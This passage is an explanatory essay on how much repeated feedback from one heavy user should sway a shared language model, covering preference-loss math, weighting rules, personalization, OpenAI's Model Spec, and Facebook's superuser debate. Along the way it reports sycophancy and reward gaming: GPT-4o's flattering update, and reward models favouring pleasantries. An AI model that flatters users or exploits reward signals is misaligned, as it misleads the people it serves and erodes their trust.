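# How much repeated or high-volume feedback from one person should shift an AI model

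## How users' ratings change a model

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text one fragment at a time. What they write depends on their weights, billions of numbers that developers set by training. In the first and longest stage, the model learns to predict the next fragment in a huge collection of text. It becomes fluent and gains a good deal of knowledge, but its answers are often unhelpful or unsafe, so developers train it further on people's judgments of its answers. Many of these people are paid annotators, and others are ordinary users, who press a thumbs-up, pick the better of two answers or complain when an answer is wrong.

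Some users rate far more answers than others. Their feedback usually goes into a shared model, one set of weights that serves everyone, so a person who gives ratings all day can affect the answers other people get. A developer therefore has to decide how a person's influence on training should grow with the number of ratings they give, and whether it should level off. The usual training methods have a default, which follows from how they turn ratings into changes to the weights.

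### Kinds of feedback

Feedback is any signal from a person about a model's output, and explicit feedback is the kind people give on purpose. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the common forms: a choice between two answers shown side by side, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single answer, or a graded scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better" (which developers often reduce to a plain A or B before training). Depending on the application, a company may train on its users' choices or only use them to compare models. Explicit feedback is rare. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that users of Meta's chatbot put a heart on about 0.1% of its messages.

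People give implicit feedback through how they react to a model's response. They may keep a draft or rewrite half of it, and *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) treats such edits as a natural source of training data. They may also rephrase their question or object to the answer. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence, and replies "I said YES or NO only." Such feedback is common. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labeled 109 conversations by hand and found feedback in more than half of the users' later messages, most of it negative.

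Feedback in users' messages is also hard to use. When Liu, Zhang and Choi had a language model sort every user message into praise, complaint or neither, it got about 55% right. Even real praise was an unreliable guide, because the requests that led to it were slightly more toxic than average, and some users were praising the model for doing something it should have refused. The training results were mixed. On one set of conversations, training a small model called Vicuna toward praised answers and away from criticized ones left its score on an easy benchmark unchanged at 6.09 and lowered its score on a harder one from 26.0 to 21.3. Training on answers that a stronger model had rewritten to address the complaints helped on the easy benchmark and hurt on the hard one.

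Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, reply that the fault lies largely with the automated judges that score such experiments. They had models revise faulty answers with and without the user's comment. On real conversations, the comment raised the share of complaints that the larger model fixed from 70% to 89%, and the smaller model's share from 26% to 53%. Yet when only the revision made with the comment had fixed the problem, an AI judge preferred that revision just 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller. The experiment tested revisions of single answers and did not train either model. On the real conversations, human checkers also agreed only weakly with the automatic test of whether a complaint had been fixed. On errors that the researchers had planted, agreement was high, and the comment again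 helped both models, the smaller one far more. The comments therefore probably contain useful information, but getting it into a model's weights is harder. An AI filter also judged that only 47.9% of the comments would apply to everyone who asked the same question. The rest were more specific to the user, as when someone asked for a pasta recipe and then said it should be vegan.

Explicit feedback also has problems. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram and WhatsApp. Users tended to skip the thumbs-up when a character asked a clarifying question and to give it at the end of a conversation, when thanks and flattery are common. A model that predicted thumbs-ups therefore favored long answers and pleasantries. Nie and colleagues kept these predictions out of the main training loop and used them only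 to help choose among candidate answers.

### From ratings to changed weights

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), uses a running example in which someone asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma"; another names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source. The person prefers the second answer. This preference is one data point, and a developer may have hundreds of thousands like it, nearly all about different questions.

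To turn choices into scores, developers mostly use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the two:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

When the scores are equal, the chance is 50%. A gap of 1 makes it 73%, and a gap of 2 makes it 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to every score would leave these chances the same.

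Nobody can look up these scores for an answer that no one has rated, so developers train a second model to estimate them. This reward model is usually a language model whose last layer they have replaced with one that outputs a single number. They adjust it to make the observed choices as probable as possible, which means making the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

L = −(1/N) × Σ log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

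The sum runs over all N comparisons. A comparison adds about 0.1 to the sum if the reward model gives the person's chosen answer a 90% chance of winning, and 2.3 if it gives that answer a 10% chance. Training therefore adjusts the reward model most in response to the choices it gets wrong.

The next step is reinforcement learning. The main model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm changes the main model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the main model from drifting too far from its starting point, because the reward model is only an estimate and has errors that the main model can exploit. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) established this pattern at OpenAI with about 40 contractors. The contractors preferred the resulting model's answers to those of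 the original GPT-3 85% of the time.

Han and colleagues also trained a reward model on a million messages to predict which ones users would give a heart, and combined its score with separate scores for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the version that gave hearts the most weight received 28% more of them than the version that gave them none. The word "bye" also appeared in 2.8% of its messages, up from 0.72%, because people often leave a heart as they end a conversation. A habit of the users who gave hearts had changed the messages that everyone using that version received.

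Some methods skip the reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) keeps the loss above but replaces each score with a measure of how much more likely the model is to write that answer than it was before training, so the comparisons adjust the main model's weights directly. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) learns from single answers marked good or bad instead of pairs, which suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Kleine Buening and colleagues compute how probable each fragment of the original answer is with and without the user's follow-up message in the model's input. They then train the model to make fragments less likely if the user's complaint lowers their probability.

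### Why volume becomes weight

Nothing in the loss identifies the person who made a comparison. Each one counts once, with weight 1/N. Now group the terms by person. If person u made n(u) of the N comparisons, and L(u) is the average loss on those, the same loss can be written as

L = Σ (n(u)/N) × L(u)

with the sum running over people. A person's weight is their share of the data. Someone who gives twice as many ratings gets twice the weight, with no upper limit, and this happens without anyone having chosen it. DPO and KTO also add up their losses example by example, so the same holds for them.

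Suppose that 1,000 people give 10 ratings each and one more person gives 2,000. The heavy rater supplies 16.7% of the 12,000 ratings, while each of the others supplies about 0.08%. The heavy rater has as much weight in the loss as 200 other people.

A person's share of the ratings does not determine their influence, which is how much the model's behavior would differ if their feedback were removed from training. Suppose one heavy rater gives 2,000 of 12,000 ratings (16.7%), all comparing a short style of answer with a long one, and the other 1,000 raters pick the short style 55% of the time. Without the heavy rater, short wins by 5,500 to 4,500. If the heavy rater always picks long, long wins by 6,500 to 5,500, and the model learns to prefer long answers instead. If the heavy rater picks short 55% of the time like everyone else, removing those 2,000 ratings doesn't change what the model learns.

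A person's influence also depends on which kinds of request they rate. Reward models score answers to many kinds, and if nobody else rates answers about Latin verse, one enthusiast's few dozen ratings may decide how the model handles it.

A tiny share of votes can also have a large effect. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) studied public leaderboards that rank AI models by applying the Bradley-Terry formula to users' votes. They removed votes and recomputed the ranking, which is the same test that defines influence. On Chatbot Arena, the best-known leaderboard, dropping 2 of 57,477 votes changed which model came first. Both votes were unusual losses by the second-place model, to models ranked 43rd and 45th. This is a worst case, since the method searches for the votes that matter most, and a leaderboard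 has far fewer numbers to fit than a language model. On MT-bench, which used expert judges and carefully written questions, changing the top model took 92 of 3,355 votes.

### Shapes a weighting rule can take

A developer who does not want the default can replace n(u) in the loss with another function of n(u), called the weighting rule. The table gives four simple weighting rules, where n is the number of ratings a person has given and c is a limit the developer picks.

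| Rule | Person's total weight | Weight of each rating |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | n | 1 |
| Square-root | √n | 1/√n |
| Capped | n up to c, then c | 1 up to c, then c/n |
| Equal per person | 1 | 1/n |

In the running example, the heavy rater has 200 times the weight of an ordinary rater under the first rule and the same weight under the last. Under the square-root rule, a person's weight grows more slowly with each rating but never stops growing. The cap doesn't affect people who give few ratings, but once a person reaches it, further ratings add no weight. This levelling off is called saturation.

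All of these resemble methods in existing systems. *Identifying and Upweighting Power-Niche Users to Mitigate Popularity Bias in Recommendations* (2025) describes a recommender that draws training examples from each user in proportion to their activity raised to a power α. Setting α to 1 gives the proportional rule, ½ gives the square-root rule, and 0 gives every user equal weight. LightGCN, another recommender, draws the same number of examples from every user. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports averages both per comparison and per annotator, so that prolific annotators cannot dominate the per-annotator average. The two averages differed by less than one point in every category.

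Language-model developers also use caps, though often on something other than ratings. Ouyang and colleagues took at most 200 prompts from any one user ID, but contractors judged the answers, so the cap limited how many of each user's questions the model practiced on. Nie and colleagues let no single AI character supply more than 3% of the conversations they selected, but they list no such limit per user. Ouyang and colleagues also had a reason to discount repeated judgments from one sitting. A contractor ranked four to nine answers at a time, which yields 6 to 36 closely related comparisons. When the team shuffled these into the data as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted, meaning it matched its training examples too closely to predict new ones well. The team fixed this by processing each ranking as a unit and dividing its loss by the number of comparisons in it.

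The phone maker OPPO has gone further and weights training records by how active their users are. *InitGen* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the model that suggests questions when someone opens the company's assistant, which has over 150 million monthly users. The model learns from clicks, and very active users supply a disproportionate share of them. The team grouped users by activity and gave each record a weight between 0.5 and 1.5, lower for groups that click more than average. In a live test, this raised the click rate by 5.7%. Nearly all of the gain came from people who seldom click, whose rate rose from 0.78% to 0.85%, while the rate among frequent clickers stayed at about 2%. The rule is still mild because no record's weight falls below 0.5, so a user's total weight within a group keeps growing in proportion to their number of records, only at a lower rate.

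## Deciding whether feedback should change one person's assistant or everyone's

A weighting rule matters only for feedback that goes into the shared model, and a lot of feedback doesn't need to go there. Take the heavy rater whose 2,000 votes for long answers outweighed 1,000 people's mild preference for short ones. The developer could instead use those votes for personalization, which means changing how the system behaves for one person only. The heavy rater would get long answers, and everyone else would keep short ones. All 2,000 votes could count because they wouldn't affect anyone else's answers.

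That approach works for feedback about response length but would be a bad way to handle a rating about a drug dose, so the developer has to sort feedback by subject before deciding how much its volume should matter.

### Sorting feedback by subject

| Subject | Example | Change this person's settings? | Change the shared model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taste and style | A user keeps choosing the longer answer | Yes | Only to pick a default for people with no settings |
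| Matters of fact | A pharmacist reports a wrong dose | No | Yes, after a check |
| Safety | A user gives a thumbs-down each time the model refuses to help make a poison | No | No |
| Contested values | A user rewards answers that take their side on abortion | Only if the user asks for that outright | Only through a deliberate consultation |

People differ a lot in the style they prefer. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examined the preferences revealed by the chat histories of 5,000 users in WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. About 60% wanted expert-level answers, while 24% wanted answers a beginner could follow. Half wanted full background, and 36% wanted brevity. They differed less on tone, with 85% preferring a serious one and 5% a casual one.

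A shared model handles such splits badly. In *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, Li, Lipton and Liu (2024) show that when many ratings compare the same two answers to the same question, the best-fitting reward model gives each answer a chance of winning equal to the share of ratings that favor it. Suppose 80% of the ratings come from people who choose the long answer nine times in ten, and 20% from people who choose it one time in ten. The reward model learns a 74% preference for the long answer, which is 16 points off for the larger group and 64 points off for the smaller one. Li and colleagues call this majority voting, but each rating counts as a vote, so one person who submits enough ratings can be the majority. They add that assuming a single set of preferences may be reasonable for factuality and safety, where people mostly want the same thing.

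The shared model still needs a default style for people who have expressed no preference. A developer can choose it by counting people rather than ratings, so the heavy rater's preference for long answers counts once.

The correct dose of a drug doesn't depend on who is asking, so one well-founded report of an error is enough to justify correcting it for everyone. If someone gives the correct dose 2,000 thumbs-downs because they dislike it, those ratings are not evidence that it is wrong. Feedback on such facts shouldn't be saved as a personal setting, because a user who preferred a false answer would keep getting it. Facts about a user should change only that user's assistant. For example, if someone is vegan, the assistant should remember this when suggesting recipes to them.

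A safety refusal often protects someone other than the user, so the user's wish to remove it is a poor reason to do so, however often they repeat it. But some complaints about refusals are right. If a model won't explain how to kill a frozen computer program, it has misinterpreted the word "kill", and the same error affects every user. The developer can treat such a complaint as a bug report and fix the shared model after reviewing it. Ten more complaints from the same person about the same refusal add little evidence, because they mainly show that the person is annoyed.

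On contested values, the developer has reasons not to let ratings change either one person's assistant or everyone's. An assistant that learned a user's politics from their thumbs-ups would slant its answers to them without being asked, and training the shared model on those thumbs-ups would slant everyone's answers. Consulting people directly is slower but lets the developer choose whom to ask. OpenAI gathered views from over 1,000 people worldwide on how its models should behave by default, and revised its published rules partly in response.

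In practice the sorting is hard because a thumbs-up doesn't come with a reason. Someone who prefers answer B may like its length, or may know that answer A has the wrong date. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (RLHF means reinforcement learning from human feedback), Coyne (2026) recommends collecting separate judgments for separate qualities, and points out that even "helpfulness" is a mixture of correctness, coherence, complexity and length. This suits paid annotators better than users, who seldom give even a single rating. A developer could have a language model guess the reason from the user's comments, but the model that Liu, Zhang and Choi used struggled even to tell praise from complaints.

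### How personalization works

The simplest kind of personalization adds text to the model's input without changing its weights. *Which AI assistant?* (Vonk, 2026) reports that in September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok could all remember things from earlier conversations and accept standing instructions, which a user writes once and which are then included in every chat. ChatGPT allowed 1,500 characters of these instructions on its free plan and 5,000 on paid plans. A single instruction such as "keep it plain" can replace many ratings, because the model no longer has to infer what the ratings had in common.

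Many people never write instructions, and some can't easily describe what they like, so Li and colleagues' method, Personalized-RLHF, learns their preferences from ratings. It gives each known user an embedding, a list of numbers that the system combines with the text of the question and answer. These numbers are trained together with the reward model, so the same answer can score high for one user and low for another. Another version of the method is based on DPO. New users get a generic embedding until the system has learned one for them. Li and colleagues tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts using GPT-J, a small language model, and the personalized models matched individual annotators' preferences better than the ordinary ones did.

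Learning a full set of preferences for each user takes a lot of ratings. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, get by with fewer by assuming that people's tastes are mixtures of a few common ingredients. They train a small number B of reward functions, R₁ to R_B, which all users share, and give person i a weight for each:

r(i) = w(i,1) × R₁ + w(i,2) × R₂ + … + w(i,B) × R_B

The weights are never negative and add up to 1. For example, suppose R₁ rewards thoroughness and R₂ rewards brevity. A long answer scores 2 on R₁ and 0 on R₂, and a short answer scores 0 and 2. For someone with weights 0.8 and 0.2, the long answer's weighted total is 1.6 and the short one's is 0.4, so the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that they choose the long one 77% of the time. With the weights swapped, they choose it 23% of the time. Learned functions are seldom this easy to interpret. For a new person, the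 system keeps the functions fixed and learns only that person's weights.

Bose and colleagues tested LoRe on PRISM, a dataset of conversations and ratings from 1,500 people in 75 countries. Each person supplied about four examples on average. For people whose ratings were not used to train the functions, LoRe predicted which of two answers they would prefer 71% of the time, compared with 61% for one reward model shared by everyone. The gain was smaller among 40 annotators who rated Reddit summaries, where LoRe reached 66.7% and the shared reward model 64.3%. Bose and colleagues did not test whether people liked the answers that a model trained this way would write.

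Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, cites related work in which as few as ten comparisons were enough to infer a person's weights. If that holds generally, the 1,000 ordinary raters have already supplied enough for a rough personal profile, and most of the heavy rater's 2,000 ratings are surplus even for the heavy rater's own assistant. (Statisticians have a formula for how quickly such settings should follow a person's ratings.)

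Jin and colleagues describe a user's preferences in words, rather than in numbers as LoRe does. In their method, Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction (RLHI), a language model reads the user's past conversations and writes a short description of their preferences, called a persona. One version of RLHI uses answers the user complained about. The model rewrites each answer to address the complaint and is trained to prefer the rewrite to the original. The other version doesn't require complaints. The model writes 64 answers to a request, a reward model given the persona scores them, and the model is trained to prefer the best answer to the worst.

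To test RLHI, an AI judge compared the trained models' answers with ChatGPT's original answers to 100 WildChat users. The starting model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, won 38.2% of the comparisons on how well its answers fitted the individual user. Training it with a reward model that ignored personas raised this to 52.7%, and letting the reward model see them raised it to 61.0%. Training that treated all users alike therefore produced nearly two thirds of this 22.8-point gain. The rewriting version of RLHI, with the persona also in the model's input, did best at 62.5%. Ten people, judging 50 answers each, preferred the two versions of RLHI to the starting model 72.6% and 74.0% of the time.

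In further experiments, Jin and colleagues found that raw user feedback helped little without the filter that removes poor rewrites. Skipping the filter cut the overall gain from more than 20 points to 2.5. They also compared training data from 1,268 users, who each contributed a few interactions, with the same amount of data from only 10 users. The larger group's data gave better results, and its advantage grew with more data. Even a model that is learning to adapt to individuals seems to benefit more from a little feedback from many users than from a lot of feedback from a few.

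The last result matters because none of these trained methods is entirely personal. LoRe uses the same reward functions for every user, and RLHI trains one model on everyone's conversations to respond to a persona. A heavy rater can therefore still influence other people's answers through these shared parts. Bose and colleagues limit this by averaging each person's loss before adding the losses together, which is the equal-per-person rule. Freedman's version of the same method adds up all the comparisons without that averaging, which is the proportional rule.

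### What personalization costs

The case for personalization is strong in matters of taste. It gives people with unusual preferences what they want, and the developer doesn't have to decide how many ratings on one side should outweigh those on the other. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* also supports personalization, arguing that no single default can suit all 500 million people who use ChatGPT each week.

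OpenAI wrote this while withdrawing an update that had made GPT‑4o flatter its users, which it blamed on too much attention to short-term feedback. Part of its remedy was more personalization. That may help users who can tell the model to stop flattering them, but a system that learns personal settings from thumbs-ups could make the problem worse. With such settings, a user who rewards praise no longer competes with users who find it irritating, as they would in a shared model. The more that user rates, the more closely the assistant will match their liking for praise. The claim that "there is no reason to limit volume" is therefore true of personal settings only when the person would still want the result on reflection.

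The same mechanism could isolate people in their own views. If someone prefers answers that agree with them on immigration, an RLHI-style persona would probably come to include that preference, and later answers would lean further toward their view. Each rating would be sincere, but the user might never notice that the assistant had stopped mentioning the other side's arguments.

Personalization also suffers from a lack of data. On PRISM, two earlier personalization methods predicted new users' choices correctly 58% and 59% of the time, a little worse than the single shared reward model. Both had beaten the shared model on the people they were trained on, one slightly and the other by a lot, so they had fitted those people's quirks and learned nothing that improved predictions for new users. Personalizing based on a poor guess about someone can be worse than treating them like everyone else.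 Since most users rarely rate anything, any method that needs many ratings will work best for those who rate most.

Even good information about a person can mislead a model. Jin and colleagues found that some users wanted step-by-step reasoning in mathematics but quick takeaways in daily advice, while other users' needs changed over time. Adding the user's persona to the input of their trained models made the answers fit the user better but follow the request slightly less well, by one to two points.

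### The limits OpenAI publishes

OpenAI sets out its limits on personalization in the Model Spec, its public description of how it wants its models to behave. It revised the document on October 29, 2026, and explained the changes in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The Spec ranks its principles by who can change them. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which compares the old and new versions, explains that guidelines are weak defaults that a model may set aside when the context implies that the user would want it to. Users can also override user-level principles, which rank one level higher, but only explicitly. They cannot override root-level principles.

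OpenAI stated in an earlier version of its Model Spec that personalization should never override any principle above the guideline level. This is one of the Spec's "red-line principles", which Mowshowitz reports are unchanged. OpenAI applies it to its own consumer products and encourages developers who build on its models to do the same, but doesn't require it.

The ranking fits the sorting by subject quite well. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that style should now adapt to what people prefer, while objectivity remains a stronger default. A user can ask the model to argue from a particular perspective, but the model should not infer that wish from a guess about what the user would like to hear. Under this rule, someone could reward one-sided answers 2,000 times and still get balanced ones until they asked for something else. This directly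 addresses the worry about isolation, at least in principle.

The October revision also added a section on context, which covers memories and past conversations. The German trade site KIberblick highlights several of its rules in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). A model should not turn a one-time request into a lasting preference unless the user says it is one. Inferred preferences must never override explicit instructions of equal or higher rank, so a user who has picked the long answer 2,000 times and now writes "keep it short" should get a short answer. Users should be able to find out how the model used what it knows about them. The model also has to consider who will read an answer, so if a user once mentioned her pregnancy, the model must not reveal it in an email it drafts to her colleagues.

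These are statements of intent, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec. The document also leaves a hard judgment to the model. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns equally against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and one that privately decides what someone "really" wants. As a compromise, the model may raise considerations a user might have missed but should leave the decision to the user. A developer who learns personal settings from ratings faces the same difficulty and usually can't ask the user in a conversation.

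### Three reasons to listen to a rater

If feedback belongs in the shared model, how much its volume should count depends on why the developer consults raters. Coyne distinguishes three roles that human judgments can play in training. The paper is mainly about recruited annotators, but its argument also applies to users.

In the role that Coyne calls extension, raters score answers as the designers would, because the designers can't score hundreds of thousands themselves. Coyne's main example is Ouyang and colleagues' work at OpenAI. They wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers, they answered contractors' questions about difficult cases, and they tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. A contractor who scores 2,000 answers as the designers would have done saves them 200 times as much work as one who scores ten, and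 it isn't unfair to count all of those ratings in full. The designers may overrule any rating they disagree with. It is still prudent to limit how much one contractor's ratings count, because the contractor may have a habit that the designers' checks miss, and the model would learn it thoroughly from 2,000 ratings. Ordinary users fit this role poorly, since nobody has told them what the designers want and they have no reason to care.

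A rating can also be evidence about a fact, and then its value depends on what the rater knows and whether the rating adds anything new. The usual argument for asking many people is Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about majority votes. If 101 people each have a 60% chance of being right and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 98% of the time. One person who gives the same answer to the same question 101 times is still right 60% of the time. Repeating an answer therefore adds almost no evidence, though one person's answers to many different questions can add a great deal. If the pharmacist corrects the doses of 200 different drugs, a strict cap on ratings per person would discard most of those corrections. The developer would do better to check a sample and use the rest if the sample is accurate.

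Ratings can instead be evidence about what a community thinks. Coyne's example is whether a model causes offense by repeating offensive words from popular songs, which depends on the standards people hold. Here the ratings work like a poll, and a pollster who interviewed one person 200 times would learn a lot about that person but little about the public. It is therefore sensible to count people rather than ratings. Coyne allows one exception, for someone who is unusually good at judging what other people find offensive. More ratings from that person would be informative, but the developer would first need a way to confirm that ability.

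In the third role, raters have authority. The developer follows their judgment because they are entitled to a say in the decision, whether or not they are right. Coyne compares such a group to a small legislature and argues that its members must be a random or representative selection of the population, and that the designers must have agreed to follow its decisions. A lone annotator has no authority just from being an annotator, so submitting more ratings can't create any, just as a citizen doesn't gain votes by visiting the polling station more often. Weighting everyone equally isn't enough either, because people who press feedback buttons are volunteers rather than a random or representative selection.

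Freedman shows one way to build this role into a system. The system learns a LoRe-style reward model for each person and assembles these models into a jury. Each juror ranks the candidate answers, and a voting rule picks the winner. A person's ratings make their own juror more accurate without giving it more say in the vote than any other juror. Freedman tested the method with simulated jurors whose values were meant to resemble those of the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries. The outcome depended substantially on who sat on the jury and which voting rule was used, choices that the method makes visible but that somebody still has to make.

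Coyne assigns roles by subject. Questions of fact need evidence, and questions of offensiveness need evidence about community standards. Style can be left largely to the designers, who own the product and have an interest in how it talks, though they may learn customers' tastes from raters. Political controversy requires authority. Coyne's debatable example is whether a model should state who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. Coyne grants that the winner is a matter of fact, but holds that the decision to answer or refuse needs democratic input. A critic could reply that this lets a panel vote to withhold a fact, and gives people who want a fact suppressed good reason to call it controversial.

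Mixing the roles also causes problems. If a company removes raters who disagree with its staff and then announces that users decide how its model behaves, it credits users with authority they didn't have, since it kept only the raters who agreed. Coyne warns that such claims can shift responsibility for harm away from the designers, who kept control. Proportional weighting can mislead the public in a similar way. If the heavy rater's 2,000 choices turned the model toward long answers, the claim that "our users prefer long answers" would be false for most users.

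Coyne also argues that vague instructions produce jumbled feedback, because some annotators try to guess company policy while others give their own opinion or try to speak for the public. A thumbs-up button has no instructions at all. If one person presses it 2,000 times, a few presses may be real corrections while many more express taste. If the developer can't tell them apart, counting every press in the shared model would treat that person's taste as knowledge, and ignoring them all would discard the corrections. It is safer to let unexplained ratings adjust that person's own style settings, count the person once when setting the shared default, and ask for a reason before treating any rating as a correction.

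## Measuring how far a few people already move the model

Once a developer has decided which feedback belongs in the shared model, the next step is to find out who supplies it. The choice of weighting rule matters a great deal if a few dozen people supply half of the ratings, but hardly at all if the busiest rater gives only twice as many as the average one. Anyone with the logs can count ratings per person, but measuring how those ratings change the model is harder.

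### Two measures of concentration

The simplest measure is the share of all ratings that comes from the most active 1% of people. In the running example of 1,001 people, that group is the heavy rater, who gave 2,000 ratings, and nine others, who gave 10 each. Together they supply 2,090 of the 12,000 ratings, or 17.4%, compared with the 1% they would supply if everyone rated equally.

This measure doesn't reflect how the ratings are divided within the top group. If ten people had given 200 ratings each, instead of one person giving 2,000, the top 1% would still supply about 17% of the ratings, but no individual would supply more than 1.7%.

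The effective number of contributors does reflect that difference. It is the number of equally active people who would produce the same concentration of feedback. If p(u) is person u's share of the ratings, then

effective number = 1 / Σ p(u)²

Squaring makes a large share count for far more than many small ones. With 1,000 equally active people, each share is 0.001, the squares add up to 0.001, and the effective number is 1,000. When the heavy rater joins them, the sum becomes

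(2,000/12,000)² + 1,000 × (10/12,000)² = 0.0278 + 0.0007 = 0.0285

and the effective number is about 35. One person supplies nearly all of the sum, so 1,001 people count as 35. If ten people had given 200 ratings each, the effective number would be 288.

Economists use the same sum of squares, which they call the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, to measure how far a few firms dominate a market. It can also be used to work out how precise an average rating is. If each person has one fixed opinion about long answers and repeats it in every rating, the average of all 12,000 ratings is only as precise as a poll of 35 people. Its margin of error is about 17 percentage points, compared with about 3 for a poll of 1,000 people.

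Neither measure shows whether the busiest people want different things from everyone else. For that, someone has to look at what they do.

### Facebook's most active users

The best-documented case is Facebook's news feed. The feed ranks posts partly by how people respond to them, so someone who likes, comments and shares all day can affect what others see. Horwitz and Seetharaman (2020) explain in *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* that a user who interacted with 1,500 posts had more influence than one who interacted with 15. In *Broken Code*, his book about the company, Horwitz compares this to a democracy in which "everyone could vote whenever they liked and as frequently as they wished."

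Hindman, Lubin and Davis (2022), in *Facebook Has a Superuser-Supremacy Problem*, measured how concentrated likes, shares, reactions and comments were among users of the 500 US pages with the most engagement. Their data covered 52 million users, according to Quay's summary in *How toxic superusers determine what everyone else sees on Facebook*. The most active 3% of users produced 52% of this activity. The top 1% produced 35%, according to a passage of the article saved on the annotation site Hypothesis (2022).

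The average person in the top 1% was therefore about 70 times as active as the average person in the bottom 97%. The two percentages also imply that the 52 million users counted as at most about 3.7 million effective contributors, a limit they would reach only if everyone within each group were equally active.

The top 1% of Facebook users is still a lot of people, and its average member supplied less than a millionth of the activity. The worry is that heavy users as a group differ from everyone else. Hindman and colleagues examined the most active 1% of a random sample of 30,000 users. Of these 300 people, 219 had posted at least 25 public comments in two months. The researchers judged that 68% of the 219, or about half of the 300, had spread misinformation, posted spam, made bigoted comments or wished violence on their opponents. They saw no large-scale evidence of bots, so most of these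 accounts apparently belonged to real people. On WNYC's *Facebook's 'Superusers'*, Lubin added that the most frequent commenters tended to be older, whiter and more conservative than other users.

The study covered only public pages and groups, used data from 2020, and had not yet been peer reviewed when the article appeared. Lubin also acknowledged that the researchers did not know exactly how the ranking worked. They inferred influence from shares of activity. Facebook rejected the inference, saying it ranks posts by what it predicts each person wants to see, "not what the most active users do." That reply is only partly convincing, because a system has to learn what people want from past behavior, and on these pages a small minority supplied most of it. But only Facebook could have settled the question, by removing that minority's activity and ranking the posts again.

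Facebook had already acted against some heavy users five years earlier. In June 2017, Mosseri announced in *Showing More Informative Links in News Feed* that the feed would demote links shared disproportionately by a "tiny group" of people who posted more than 50 times a day. Such links tended to be clickbait, sensationalism or misinformation. A Reuters report in Fortune, *Facebook Is Changing Its News Feed Algorithm Again* (2017), put the group at 0.1%, apparently of all users, which would have been about 2 million people. The change applied only to links to individual articles, and volume was one signal among many. Nieman Lab (2017) noted that Facebook didn't look at what the links contained, because it considered the correlation between heavy posting and poor content strong enough.

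This goes further than a cap, because extra shares from heavy sharers could lower a link's rank instead of adding nothing. That is reasonable when volume is good evidence of spam. But a chatbot developer who copied the rule could end up marking down the pharmacist's 200 corrections because there were so many.

An internal proposal called Sparing Sharing would have applied the same idea more broadly, reducing the spread of any content that hyperactive users favored disproportionately. Horwitz and Seetharaman report that it came from a team under Carlos Gomez Uribe, who had run Netflix's recommendation system before joining Facebook in January 2017. The hyperactive accounts were far more partisan than average, and some appeared on the platform up to 20 hours a day, which suggested bots or people working in shifts. The change would have most affected content popular with the far right and far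 left, and moderate users would have gained influence. Facebook's data scientists also thought it would make the feed harder for spammers and foreign governments to manipulate.

Joel Kaplan, Facebook's policy chief, and other executives thought it unfair to dedicated users. People familiar with the discussions recalled Kaplan asking what would happen to a troop of Girl Scouts who became super-sharers to promote their cookies. Kaplan later said he didn't remember the example but had been concerned about publishers with enthusiastic followings. The executives also worried about politics, since several proposed changes would have affected conservatives more than liberals in the United States. Uribe agreed that this was true of proposals like Sparing Sharing but said the opposite was true in other countries.

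The Girl Scout objection applies somewhat to Sparing Sharing, which could have held back the cookie posts because the scouts promoted them so hard. It applies much less to a cap, because 20 scouts who reached the cap would count for as much as any other 20 people who reached it. The political objection is harder to answer, because any limit on volume moves influence from active people to inactive ones, and one side of politics may have more active people. But having no limit would favor that side, so wanting to stay neutral doesn't settle which rule to use.

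Mark Zuckerberg heard both sides in a short meeting and, according to people briefed on it, told the team to go ahead but cut the weighting by 80%. Uribe left the company within the year. An effort to promote news stories that drew engagement from a broad range of users, not only partisans, also survived in part.

Rosen (2020), in *Investments to Fight Polarization*, replied for Facebook that Horwitz and Seetharaman had picked out a few isolated initiatives and ignored many others, such as its 2018 decision to favor posts from friends and family over news. Rosen did not mention Sparing Sharing. Neither account includes measurements of how the weakened version affected the feed, so the case is better evidence about how companies argue over such limits than about how well the limits work.

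Similar concentration appears elsewhere on social media. *What a New Study Reveals About the Production-Consumption Gap on Social Media* (Iyer, 2025) describes a frequent finding that a tiny minority of very active users produces most political content, which can mislead citizens and researchers about what the public thinks.

### Annotators and chatbot users

Published figures for chatbots are scarcer, and most are counts of conversations or messages, not ratings. They suggest that chatbot use can be even more concentrated than activity on Facebook.

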